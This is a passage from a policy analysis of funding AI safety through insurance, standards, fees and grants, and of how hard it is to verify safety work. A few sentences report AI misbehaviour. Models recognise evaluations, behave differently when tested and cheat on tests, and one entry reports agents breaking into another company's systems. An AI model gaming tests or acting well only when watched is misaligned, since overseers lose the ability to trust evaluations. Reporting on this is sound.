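Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay every year, before anything has gone wrong. If a developer has a 2 percent annual chance of a $2 billion claim, its insurer expects to pay out $40 million a year and has to charge at least that much. A safeguard that halves the chance could cut the annual premium by $20 million. The developer has a reason to install the safeguard if it costs less than it saves, provided the insurer can tell that it works.

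Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer will pay for their accidents. Insurers try to prevent this by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting their operations or refusing cover. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to log in with more than a password.

Evidence from other industries on whether insurance reduces harm is mixed. Trout cites studies in which insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, but sometimes increased small, frequent pollution. In another study, American drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30 percent safer. They were already safer than average, so the result may not apply to drivers who would refuse, or to developers that have no choice.

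A $2 billion policy would cover only 0.4 percent of a $500 billion disaster, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the rest. Trout replies that raising the limit beyond a certain point would make little difference, because neither insurers nor developers would do much more to prevent accidents. The largest developers could also pay $2 billion themselves. For them, the benefit of insurance would have to come from the insurer's inspections, from shared research, or from the insurer judging the risk more soberly than an optimistic founder would.

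### An insurer that developers own together

A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. If all the leading developers had to join one, it could pay for research that none of them would fund alone. It could fund the $60 million deception detector in the earlier example by charging each of the three developers $20 million, and none could get the detector without paying its share.

The mutual would value the research only for the claims it prevented. Trout expects the mutual to pay for work such as controlling untrustworthy AI agents and testing for dangerous capabilities, but not for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' current products. Public grants would still have to support the speculative work.

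Trout's main precedent is American nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, the operators created an institute that inspects plants and a mutual insurer that covers them. The insurer accepts only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Since 1975, every operator had been liable for part of the cost of a major accident at any plant, but it would have to pay only after the accident, and this shared liability had not been enough to bring about such a system. Trout thinks paying premiums in advance made the difference, though the fright of a real accident could explain the change just as well.

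*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests a mutual for the leading developers, along with government guarantees and bonds whose investors lose money in a catastrophe. It also proposes that ordinary insurers set up a research body like the one American car insurers use to test vehicles. Its authors include insurers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic staff, though not all of the authors endorse every claim.

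A mutual would give competitors power over each other. They could use it to discipline a careless member, or to set rules that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. A government that required membership would have to supervise the rules.

### When compulsory insurance fails

Trout does not expect every insurance requirement to improve safety. He contrasts a design that would achieve little with one that might work:

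| Design choice | Likely to achieve little | More likely to work | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and business users | A few leading developers | Insurers study large customers more closely |
| Risks covered | Mainly routine accidents | Named catastrophes | Customers already punish many routine failures |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | At least about $2 billion | Insurers cannot wait for losses to teach them the price |
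| Permitted insurers | Any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers independent of any one developer | A subsidiary would do little to restrain its parent |

If a developer is liable only when it has been careless, its insurer can save money by helping it hide evidence or argue that it followed normal industry practice. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information. A single insurer for the whole industry might even oppose safety research that raised the standard of care courts expect. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless.

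The better design requires more cover than insurers are likely to offer. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer, and threatening to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't form one.

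Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary AI agents, and think insurers could provide cover in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They advise insurers to exclude risks of this kind that insurers cannot yet cover, such as losses from a failure at the company that supplied the model. The market alone might therefore not charge developers for the risks that matter most here.

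Insurers' record on pricing rare disasters partly supports both sides. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of that year's premiums in claims. The attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, caught insurers completely unprepared. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought about, even with poor data, but not one they have missed.

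If insurers cannot judge how safe each developer is, they can still base premiums on its size and the industries it serves. This would discourage developers from expanding too fast, but doing more safety work would not lower a developer's premium.

### Standards that fall on the wrong company

A safety standard also makes companies bear the cost of reducing risk, and it can backfire if it applies only to a developer's customers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a general-purpose developer brings a system to some level of safety, *β*₀. A specialist, such as a maker of medical software, then raises it to *β*₁. They share a revenue that grows with the final level, and each bears its own costs:

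- Developer's profit: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²
- Specialist's profit: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Here *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, *r* is 4, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are both 1. Without regulation, each company adds one unit of safety and the product reaches safety level 2.

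Now the government requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6. The developer can stop doing safety work, because the specialist has to meet the standard anyway. Stopping saves the developer 1 and reduces its revenue by only 0.8, so the rule makes the product less safe.

| Minimum standard | Safety of developer's model | Safety of final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
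| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Specialist 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| Developer 1.2, specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A stricter rule for the specialist raises safety, but the developer does only enough work to stop the specialist from giving up, and takes all the profit. Each company gets only half the revenue from its own safety work, so neither would do enough voluntarily. Standards for both commit them to do more, which makes the product safer and leaves both better off.

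The example fixes the split of revenue, but the paper's main model lets the companies bargain over it before the work begins. The backfiring effect persists in a wide range of settings. It does not appear in Tsoy's model, probably because the supplier there negotiates its fees after training, when neglecting safety would weaken its bargaining position.

Like Tsoy's model, the backfiring model assumes perfect enforcement. It also omits harm to outsiders, so a rule that reduced the companies' profits might still be worthwhile. The model supports placing at least part of the duty on the general-purpose developer, but it is little help in deciding how strict the standard should be.

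### Sanctions and rewards in a race

Han and colleagues' *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* models a race in which developers can sanction unsafe rivals or reward safe ones. Two developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. Working safely costs money and takes longer. If the winner has worked unsafely throughout, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning the most.

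If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, two developers who both work unsafely earn 1.5 times as much per round, but they keep it only if there is no disaster. Both would therefore do better by working safely if the chance of disaster is above one third. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize, so without incentives, safe work becomes the norm only when the chance exceeds 78 percent. Between one third and 78 percent, developers tend to work unsafely although they would be better off if they all worked safely.

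A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. It can also speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Doing either also slows the developer down somewhat.

In the range between one third and 78 percent, sanctions reduce unsafe work even when they slow the developer imposing them as much as they slow its target. Rewards work only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow the giver, and sanctions are usually at least as effective. Developers that give rewards tend to disappear, because those that work safely without rewarding anyone do better. A government could avoid this free-riding by paying for the rewards itself.

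The over-regulation mentioned earlier arises when the chance of disaster is below one third. Strong sanctions, unlike rewards, can then stop developers from taking risks that would have benefited them on average. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medicines.

This advice depends on an assumption that favours rewards, which is that a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's gains but does not harm the public. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize was worth, safe work would be better for society as a whole once the chance of disaster exceeded 17 percent. Some of the regulation classed as excessive in the model would then be sensible caution.

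### Paying for research with charges on developers

A government can use the money from charges to fund safety research, as in Trout's plan to match developers' contributions with money from insurance fees and Jones's suggested tax on AI chips. Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary version in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. An independent matchmaker would help pairs of developers share data, computing power or designs. Each deal would speed up their work, so they would pay a fee equal to the extra damage the deal is likely to cause. The matchmaker would spend the fee on alignment research.

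The fee is *r* = *λe*^(−*λτ*) × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ* × *D*, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The formula has three parts:

1. The chance that a system is safe is 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the years of safety research before release and *λ* is how fast that research succeeds. Losing a year lowers the chance by about *λe*^(−*λτ*).
2. The deal multiplies the value of each developer's AI by *k*. If this value normally grows at a yearly rate of *μ*, each developer reaches the point of release about (*k* − 1)/*μ* years sooner, and the formula adds the two together.
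3. *D* is the cost of a disaster.

Suppose *λ* is 0.1 and *τ* is five years, so a system has a 39 percent chance of being safe. Suppose also that a deal adds 5 percent to the value of two developers' AI, which normally grows by 50 percent a year. Each developer gains a tenth of a year's growth, and the two gains together lower the chance of safety by 1.2 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee is $12 billion.

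If each developer's AI is worth $500 billion, the deal brings them $50 billion, so they could easily afford the fee. But they would save money by dealing directly unless finding, negotiating and checking the deal themselves cost more than $12 billion. Kapelko assumes these costs are high and proposes excluding developers that bypass the matchmaker from its future deals. That threat works only if developers expect many valuable deals in the future.

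Kapelko's scheme also charges nothing to a developer that races ahead alone, however dangerous its system. It is voluntary because no authority can tax every developer in the world, but a national government could charge the developers within its reach for the risk itself.

Revenue from the fee may also fail to match the cost of research. As safety research succeeds, the correct fee eventually falls and the fund grows more slowly. Kapelko suggests keeping the fee fixed, which would overcharge developers later.

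The scheme does more harm than good if too much of the funded research makes AI more capable. Suppose a dollar of capability work does three times as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good. The break-even share of capability work is then 25 percent. If 20 percent of a $100 million fund ends up advancing capabilities, the remaining $80 million of safety work outweighs harm equivalent to $60 million. At 30 percent, harm equivalent to $90 million outweighs the $70 million of safety work, and a bigger fund would increase the net loss.

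Under a stricter calculation, any leakage into capability work becomes dangerous if the fund is large enough, because capability work speeds up the race immediately while the benefits of safety research take time to build up. Kapelko would therefore have the fund reject projects whose results correlate too closely with general capability, but admits that there is no agreed way to apply this test to interpretability research.

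## Can safety work be verified well enough to pay for it?

Like Kapelko's fund, any government that pays for safety work has to tie a grant to something an auditor can check, such as what the developer spent or how its model scores on a test, and the developer may be able to meet that condition without making its systems safer.

### Conditions a grant could set

| Condition | What an auditor can check | How a developer could comply without improving safety |
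|---|---|---|
| Spending | Invoices, payroll and bank records | Book ordinary costs as safety costs |
| Staff | Contracts, job titles and time sheets | Give product engineers safety titles |
| Computing power | Logs of which chips ran which jobs | Run product training under the safety team's name |
| Publications | Whether the papers exist and seem sound | Split one minor result into several papers |
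| Test scores | A model's score on an agreed test | Train the model for that test |
| Outside replication | Whether another team gets the same result | Pick results that are easy to repeat but unimportant |
| Access for auditors | Whether auditors saw the models, records and staff they asked for | Open the doors and do little safety work |

Safety work uses money, staff and computing power, and it produces publications, test scores and replicated results. Access is useful mainly because it makes the other conditions easier to check.

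If safety work is defined loosely, developers can claim a subsidy for ordinary product work without cheating. According to Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, eight research areas would qualify for the 25 percent American tax credit discussed earlier. They include data privacy and ways for people and AI to work together, so a developer might claim the credit for making its chatbot a better office assistant. Haykel expects the credit's publication requirement to give outsiders a straightforward way to judge whether the research is meaningful. But a paper doesn't show how much the research cost, so a developer could publish a good one and claim ten times what it spent.

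Spending can also match its stated purpose and still harm the people it is meant to protect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* describes a US government grant for protecting residents of public housing. The housing department set few rules, and officials bought facial recognition cameras and used them to watch and evict residents.

Conditions also need enforcing. When US agencies audit grant recipients, they mostly look for fraud and financial mistakes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Agencies take money back over procedural failures, but almost never withhold it from recipients that break the substantive terms. For example, senators found that the Justice Department had not checked whether police forces were obeying civil rights laws, which was a condition of their grants for crime-prediction software. If agencies enforced a safety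 subsidy the same way, they would penalize developers for poor record-keeping but rarely for failing to do useful research.

### Relabelling under a Chinese tax cut

The best evidence on relabelling comes from ordinary research and development (R&D). *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme that cuts a company's tax rate if its R&D spending reaches a set share of its sales. From 2008, the share was 3 percent for large companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 6 percent for small ones. Companies that qualified paid 15 percent tax on profits instead of 25 percent.

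This gives companies near the threshold a strong reason to report a little more R&D. Suppose a large company has sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and R&D of 29 million. Reporting another 1 million yuan of R&D would save it about 10 million in tax.

The researchers used tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year and found that the tax cut clearly changed what companies reported. Many companies reported R&D just above the threshold for their own size, with no such cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies began to cluster at 3 percent only after a 2008 reform removed their other tax breaks.

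To find out how much of the change was real, the researchers looked at companies' other administrative expenses. Chinese companies record R&D as an administrative expense, alongside items like office salaries and travel. A company that does more research has no particular reason to spend less on travel, but one that relabels travel as research will report lower travel spending. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. For large companies, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

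Chen and colleagues then fitted a model of companies' choices to the data for large companies, which do more than 80 percent of the R&D. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported R&D on average. The share ranged from 4.3 percent for a company at the 10th percentile to 42.3 percent at the 90th. Companies with few good research opportunities relabelled the most.

Relabelling made up a much larger share of the growth in reported R&D than of the total. Suppose a company raises its real R&D from 100 to 116, the median increase among companies that responded to the tax cut, and relabels the average share of what it reports. It then reports 153, so 37 of the 53 units of reported growth, or about 70 percent, are relabelled spending. The figure is rough because it combines a median with an average, but it suggests that growth in reported spending can greatly overstate a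 subsidy's effect.

Some of the drop in administrative expenses may have been real, because the tax cut could have led companies to move resources into research or keep better accounts. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, their other estimates barely changed.

Some conditions are also hard to police, according to the study. China's sales tax system keeps invoices from both sides of a transaction, so companies could not easily invent expenses. But they could misclassify real ones, and an audit may not spot this. The programme also required 30 percent of a company's workers to have college degrees and 10 percent to work in R&D, but tax officials find it hard to verify what each worker does.

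### What the Chinese estimate means for safety subsidies

The worked example from the opening section can show how much damage relabelling on this scale would do. As before, the government pays 75 percent of claims up to 100 units. The developer fills as much of its claim as it can with relabelled work and does real work for the rest.

| Share of the claim relabelled | Real safety work | Benefit minus cost of work | Public cost per extra unit of real work |
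|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (10th percentile in China) | 96 | 100 | 0.84 |
| 24.2% (average) | 76 | 98 | 1.08 |
| 42.3% (90th percentile) | 58 | 94 | 1.46 |

Without a subsidy the net benefit is only 44, so even heavy relabelling leaves most of the subsidy's gain. But if relabelling matched the Chinese average, the government would get slightly better value from an equally productive outside group, which would cost 1.00 per unit.

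Chen and colleagues are similarly tolerant of the programme they studied. In their model, the programme breaks even if doubling average R&D across the economy raises each company's productivity by 6.9 percent through spillovers, and earlier studies often find larger spillovers than that.

AI developers could probably relabel more than Chinese manufacturers did, because passing off one kind of AI research as another is easier than passing off office costs as research when the same people may do both kinds on the same chips. Firms also relabel more when the subsidy is more generous. In the model, with a 6 percent threshold, cutting the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raises the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points.

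On the other hand, there are only a few leading AI developers, so a government could examine each of them closely. In the Chinese study, an ordinary tax credit does more for research than a threshold when relabelling is difficult, but a threshold can do better when relabelling is easy, because fewer companies claim and officials can inspect each one more thoroughly. A safety subsidy would have few claimants under either design, so a threshold would offer less of an advantage.

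A threshold also makes relabelling even a small amount of spending very profitable. In Haykel's example, a developer with $40 million of qualifying research can claim the credit on all of it if that exceeds the previous year's total. A developer that fell $100,000 short could relabel that much other spending and claim on the full amount. The original memo on the same proposal limits the credit to the increase, which reduces this incentive.

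### OpenAI's computing pledge

Computing power looks easier to audit than research spending because data centres can log what each chip does. But a promise of computing power has to be precise, and the OpenAI pledge mentioned earlier was not. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than all humans combined.

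About six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. According to Tech Brew, a later *New Yorker* investigation also put the share at 1 to 2 percent, as Arbel does, and found that even this was on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

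One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The source gave several possible readings, and the amount OpenAI owed differs greatly between them. Suppose the company had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, and call one chip running for a year a chip-year.

| Reading of the pledge | Owed in the first year | Owed over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20,000 chip-years | 80,000 chip-years |
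| 5 percent every year | 5,000 chip-years | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1 percent a year for three years, then 17 percent | 1,000 chip-years | 20,000 chip-years |

OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year. Under the last interpretation of the promise, a team with 1 percent of the chips would have received everything it was due by then, so even an auditor with perfect records could not have determined whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

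The words "secured to date" also meant that the pledge was based on the computing power secured by July 2023. If a developer's total doubles every year, 20 percent of the original amount is 2.5 percent of the total three years later. A grant should instead specify the type of chip and the number of hours due each quarter, and let an auditor read the logs.

A requirement to publish would not have revealed the problem, because the team released a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. When OpenAI disbanded the team, which had numbered about 25, it moved the remaining members to other work inside the company. A condition on the number of safety staff would have revealed this change only if the auditor had checked what the reassigned staff were doing.

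### When a grant measures only some of the work

Even honest measurement can do harm if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers who neglect creativity when their pay depends on test scores, and explains when an employer should avoid performance pay.

In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the cost to the worker depends only on the total. With two tasks, of which the employer can measure only one, the worker's pay-off is

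*at*₁ + *f* − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Here *t*₁ is effort on the measured task, *t*₂ is effort on the other, *a* is the bonus for each unit of measured effort, *f* is fixed pay, and *C* is the cost of effort. The model leaves out measurement errors, which make a bonus risky for the worker.

1. An extra hour costs the worker the same whichever task it goes to.
2. On the measured task the hour earns *a*, and on the other it earns nothing.
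3. A worker who cares only about pay therefore puts every hour into the measured task, however small the bonus.
4. If *a* is zero, a worker who is willing to do some work anyway has no financial reason to neglect either task.

Fixed pay can therefore be the best contract even when the employer can measure one task accurately. More generally, the bonus for a task should be smaller when the other tasks competing for the same person's time are harder to measure.

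Suppose an AI developer has 50 safety researchers and cannot quickly hire more. Some train its model to do better on an agreed safety test, and the rest look for dangers that nobody has a test for. Either kind of work is worth 20√*n* to society and 5√*n* to the developer when *n* researchers do it. Because the developer gets some benefit from both kinds, a small bonus shifts only part of its effort.

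| Bonus per researcher on the tested work | Researchers on tested work | Researchers on untested work | Total benefit | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 10 | 190 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 5 | 179 | 34 |
| 2.14 | 49 | 1 | 160 | 105 |

As the government pays more, test results improve but society benefits less, because tested and untested work compete for the same 50 researchers. If the developer could hire as many researchers as it wanted at a constant cost, the bonus would increase tested work without reducing untested work. A test-based grant is therefore more dangerous while experienced safety researchers are scarce.

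Holmström and Milgrom suggest that an employer give work that is easy to measure to one person, with strong performance pay, and work that is hard to measure to another, with weaker incentives. A government could likewise pay a testing company for each serious flaw it finds, and give other groups fixed grants for open-ended research.

They also find that an employer should restrict outside activities most when the main job is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run personal errands during working hours, because neglecting the job already lowers their pay. An official on a fixed salary needs stricter rules because their pay stays the same. For a safety grant, this suggests funding a separate team whose staff and chips may not be used for products. An auditor could check that separation more easily than the purpose of every experiment. If the developer disbanded the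 team, as OpenAI did, it would have to repay the money.

### How test scores and replications mislead

A developer can train its model on the questions in a safety test, much as some teachers have helped pupils cheat. Holmström and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her classes the answers to a state exam to improve her own rating. Keeping the test questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, but the developer can still tune its model to the kind of question it expects.

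Competitors can also exploit the scoring rule. The US National Institute of Justice ran a contest to predict which offenders would reoffend. Researchers quoted by the Federation of American Scientists say the contest encouraged entrants to exploit its metrics, which produced trivial solutions that could not work in practice.

AI adds a difficulty that school exams don't have, because a model may behave differently when it is tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that models can recognise an evaluation. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reported cheating in tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would earn its developer an undeserved grant, even if the developer had been honest.

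Preparing for a test can also waste effort, even if the scores remain accurate. An article in Education Next considers schools that all spend three weeks preparing for an exam. The better schools still get the better scores, but every school has lost three weeks of teaching that would have built lasting skills. Similarly, a government might find that safer models score higher on its test and conclude that paying for scores works well, even though every developer is spending much of its grant on test preparation.

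One way to detect this is to write a second test after the work has finished. Suppose a developer cuts its model's rate of dangerous answers from 20 to 5 percent on the agreed test, but only from 20 to 17 percent on the new one. A fifth of the improvement carried over, and the government could pay for that fifth. This is a much better basis for payment than the original score, though a model that recognises evaluations might recognise the new test too.

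Replication works better for research findings. It catches invented results and those that depend on one team's unusual set-up. But repeating an experiment on an unreleased model requires access to that model and a lot of computing power, so a government could afford to check only a sample.

Suppose a government checks one project in ten, and a developer can save £1 million by faking a project. To make faking unprofitable, the developer would have to lose more than £10 million when caught. A penalty of that size would also frighten honest researchers, because sound work sometimes fails to replicate. The government could avoid this by imposing the penalty only if it also found false records, and by paying in full for careful work whose result did not hold up.

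Publication counts are the weakest of these measures because they capture only quantity, which is easier to measure than quality, as Holmström said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan. Requiring publication still helps spread results.

### What auditors can check now

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 gives outside auditors a role at Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes the four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

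1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they follow human intentions, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines the company.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not require the companies to publish the audit results. It was also not designed to support a subsidy. An auditor might confirm that a developer monitors its models properly without finding out how many hours its researchers spent on safety or whether their work achieved anything.

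A government could make some of the accord's promises conditions of a grant. The auditor would report to the government as well as to the developer, and payments would stop if the developer withdrew access. The government would also need its own standard, because the companies meet regularly under the accord to set standards and would otherwise help decide what they had to do for the money. Companies could also favour lenient auditors if they chose and paid the auditors themselves, a risk the Institute for Law & AI warned about with private certifiers.

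Illinois's audit law and California's registry of auditors may increase the supply of people who can do this work. Governments need such people in-house too. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the panels judging US grants vary in their knowledge of AI, and recommends bringing in technical experts through temporary exchanges and targeted hiring.

How much an auditor can verify depends on the kind of access they have. Someone who can only send questions to a model can score it on a test, but cannot tell whether the developer trained it on similar questions. Training records would help settle that. An auditor can also use computing logs to see which team used which chips, and private interviews with staff to find out whether a "safety" project was really product work. An evaluator working inside the company could also see which requests managers rejected, and would have discovered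 the Superalignment team's problem much earlier. But an inside evaluator may become friendly with the staff, and can be of little use to the public if the company controls what goes into the report.

These verification tools are good enough for a government to pay for specific things, such as a number of chip-hours on a named project, a testing tool that other developers can run, or a finding that an outside team has repeated. They are less reliable for checking claims under a subsidy that covers a percentage of everything a developer calls safety work. They are weakest for certifying that a whole system is safe, because that requires tests that show how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

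### A trial of grant terms

A government could find out how much difference stricter terms make by assigning them at random. It would fund several hundred projects and require accounts and a final report from all of them. Half would also have to accept staff interviews, inspection of computing logs and a new test at the end. Every applicant would agree in advance to a full examination afterwards, in which experts who did not know which terms applied would judge how much of the money each project claimed was spent on real safety work.

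Suppose 24 percent of projects on ordinary terms were relabelled product work, which is close to the average share of spending relabelled in China, and stricter terms halved this. The trial would need about 160 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 320, is more than five times the number of projects the Alignment Project funded in its first round. If stricter terms cut relabelling from 40 to 10 percent, about 32 projects in each group would be enough.

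The leading developers are harder to study because there are so few of them. If one company had projects in both groups, it could move its relabelled work into the projects on ordinary terms. The government could instead put all of a company's projects on the same terms and switch them from year to year, in a different order for each company. This would take longer, and a company might save its most doubtful claims for the years with easier terms.

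The experts may also misjudge the projects, so the government should test the experts first. It could ask developers for records of finished projects, including some product work that their staff had written up to look like safety research. It could then see how many of the disguised projects the experts identified.

Suppose 24 of 100 claims are disguised product work. Experts who catch 80 percent of these and wrongly reject 10 percent of the genuine claims would approve 68 genuine projects and five disguised ones. Only 7 percent of the approved projects would then be disguised, but the experts would have turned away about eight genuine ones. If they caught only 30 percent of the disguised projects, the disguised share of approved projects would be 20 percent. In the earlier example, an equally productive outside group becomes the better buy at roughly that level.

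## Does public money add safety work or replace it?

Subsidizing a genuine safety research project can still be a poor use of public money, because the developer might have paid for the project anyway. To work out what a grant added, a government has to compare what happened with what the developer would have done without the grant.

Suppose a developer would have spent £60 million on safety this year without help. It receives a £10 million grant, spends all of it on safety, and cuts its own safety spending by £7 million, to £53 million. Total safety spending is £63 million, which is £3 million more than it would have been without the grant. The grant's additionality, the share of subsidised work that would not have happened otherwise, is 30 percent. Each extra pound of work cost the government £3.33.

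An auditor who traced the grant would find that the developer spent every pound as promised. A comparison with last year would also mislead, because it would show a rise of £13 million. The relevant figure is the £60 million, which nobody outside the company can observe.

### Why a developer might cut its own budget

Developers have commercial reasons to do some safety work. A developer that maximises profit will spend on safety until another dollar spent there earns no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If someone else pays for the same kind of safety work, the developer gains less from its own next dollar of safety spending and moves the money elsewhere. On this argument, outside funding for commercially useful safety work adds very little to the total amount of safety work, even if the money goes to a university whose results the developer can use.

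The worked example from the opening section shows how complete the replacement can be. There the developer does 6.25 units of safety work on its own. Now the government pays for a fixed amount of the same work:

| Publicly funded work | Developer's own work | Total | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 18.75 |

The client firms in Tsoy's model cut back in the same way when their supplier did more safety training.

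A 75 percent subsidy, by contrast, makes every further unit cheaper, so the developer does 100 units, 93.75 more than it would without the subsidy. The argument is therefore much stronger against fixed grants than against percentage subsidies, unless the subsidy has a low cap. If the government paid 75 percent of the cost of only the first five units, the developer would still do 6.25, and the government would have spent 3.75 without adding any safety work.

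The argument also has exceptions. Some research could reduce the risk of catastrophe without helping anyone's business, such as theoretical work that may matter only for much more capable systems, or ways for countries to verify a treaty on AI. Developers are unlikely to fund much of this, so public money would mostly add to it. Who does the work can also matter, because researchers who care about preventing a catastrophe may look harder for hidden problems than a company that mainly needs its models to appear safe.

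A more basic objection is that work can be commercially useful and still go unfunded. In the deception-detector example, none of the three developers would have built the detector alone, although together they would have gained more than it cost. A government should therefore ask whether a project is worth its full cost to any single company. Public research can also make a developer's own safety work more valuable. For example, if a public test exposes a flaw in a model, the developer has a new reason to pay for a fix.

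Public money could also replace private safety work more slowly. Visible failures worry companies, governments and the public, and lead to more safety work, so research that prevents such failures might mean developers do less later. This is speculative, and it would be a poor reason to let accidents happen. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, developers gained stronger commercial reasons to invest in security and control. Their spending before then is therefore a bad guide to what they would now do without subsidies.

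### What ordinary research subsidies added

Some of the best evidence that grants can add research comes from *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), a study of a US Department of Energy programme that gives small energy companies early-stage grants of about $150,000. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, and a separate office sets the cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so the losers show roughly what the winners would have done without the money.

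*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier draft, found that the grant raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent and its chance of earning any revenue from 52 to 63 percent. Patents increased too, but the estimates vary widely. The National Academies cite the 2017 article for an increase of at least 30 percent in patents weighted by citations, while *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) puts the increase at about 250 percent. These outcomes suggest that the grants attracted private money on average, but they do not measure how much the winners changed their own research spending.

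Larger follow-up awards of $1 million did less than the first grants, with little measurable effect beyond some increase in patents. The first grant's effect on patents also fell by 20 percent with each previous award a company had won. Howell concludes in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that awards seem to replace private investment at larger firms that win many of them.

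Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to British tax relief in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* In 2008 the government doubled the asset limit for its more generous scheme to €86 million. The researchers compared companies on either side of the new limit, using their assets from 2007, before most had reason to adjust them. The generous scheme cut the cost of research by about a fifth, and companies just under the limit later filed about 76 percent more patents, which relabelling alone would not produce. Companies working on similar technologies also patented more, but only in fields with fewer than about 200 firms.

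Evaluators often express additionality as the extra research spending per pound of tax relief. Companies used some of the relief to replace their own spending if the figure is below £1, and increased their own spending if it is above £1. The official estimates come from *Evaluation of the research and development expenditure credit*, which covers the scheme used mainly by large companies, and from a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament about the scheme for smaller ones.

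| Companies | Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Official estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized | £2.90 to £3.90 | £0.60 to £1.28 |
| Large | £1.90 | £2.40 to £2.70 |

The two sets of figures differ on which group responds more. The £1.90 for large companies is also partly an extrapolation. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated it from the lowest response consistent with their data on companies near the size limit, which were far smaller than most large research companies. They warn against applying their results to companies of every size, because the strong effects came from companies in industries that were short of cash.

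### When the money goes into higher pay

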